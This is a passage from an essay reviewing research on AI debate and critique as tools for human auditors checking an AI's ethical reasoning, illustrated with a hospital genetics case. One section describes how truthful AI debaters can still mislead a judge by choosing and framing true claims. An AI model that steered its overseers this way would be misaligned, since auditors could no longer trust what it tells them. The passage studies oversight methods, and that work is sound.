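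In an experiment where all the judges were AIs, criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to a single critique. If the same is true of human auditors, a hospital could get most of the benefit by asking a second AI for one page of objections, which would also give the auditor less to read than a full debate. But the experiment covered only five combinations, which is too few to establish a general rule.

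Whether debate helps also seems to depend on what information the judge has. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat having the judges answer alone. Some early, short debates about difficult reading questions didn't help people either. An auditor who has only the AI's one-page justification might therefore benefit a lot from an opposing debater that has read the whole clinic file, but less if she has read the file herself.

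### Truthful debaters and fallible judges

Debaters can mislead a judge without lying. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true claims to make and how to frame them.

People can also make mistakes when they check the disputed points. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who questions an AI about a claim and accepts the claim only after it passes enough checks. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. For example, a check might expose a false claim half the time, while the person might misread one result in twenty.

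| Number of checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% |

The best number of checks therefore depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and on the person's expertise and tiredness, since a longer review leaves less effort for each check. Zhang and colleagues prove their results for claims that are definitely true or false, where each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. "The father was told that daughters can inherit the variant" meets these conditions, but "The father's refusal should count for little" doesn't meet them in any way that a committee could test.

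The experiments on AI debate with human judges likewise used factual claims. The closest study on moral questions appears to be *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). In it, three models that are now old, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. The study examined which values the models invoked, whether they reached agreement, and how the order of speaking affected whom they blamed. Its results don't show whether reading the debates would help a person judge an AI's moral reasoning more accurately.

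Debate would probably help most with the factual parts of an ethical audit. An opposing AI could tell the auditor that the father thinks only sons can inherit the variant, and she could confirm this in the notes. It could also point out that this belief weakens his refusal, an interaction she might have missed. But if the two AIs disagreed about how much the weakened refusal should count, she couldn't settle the question by checking the notes.
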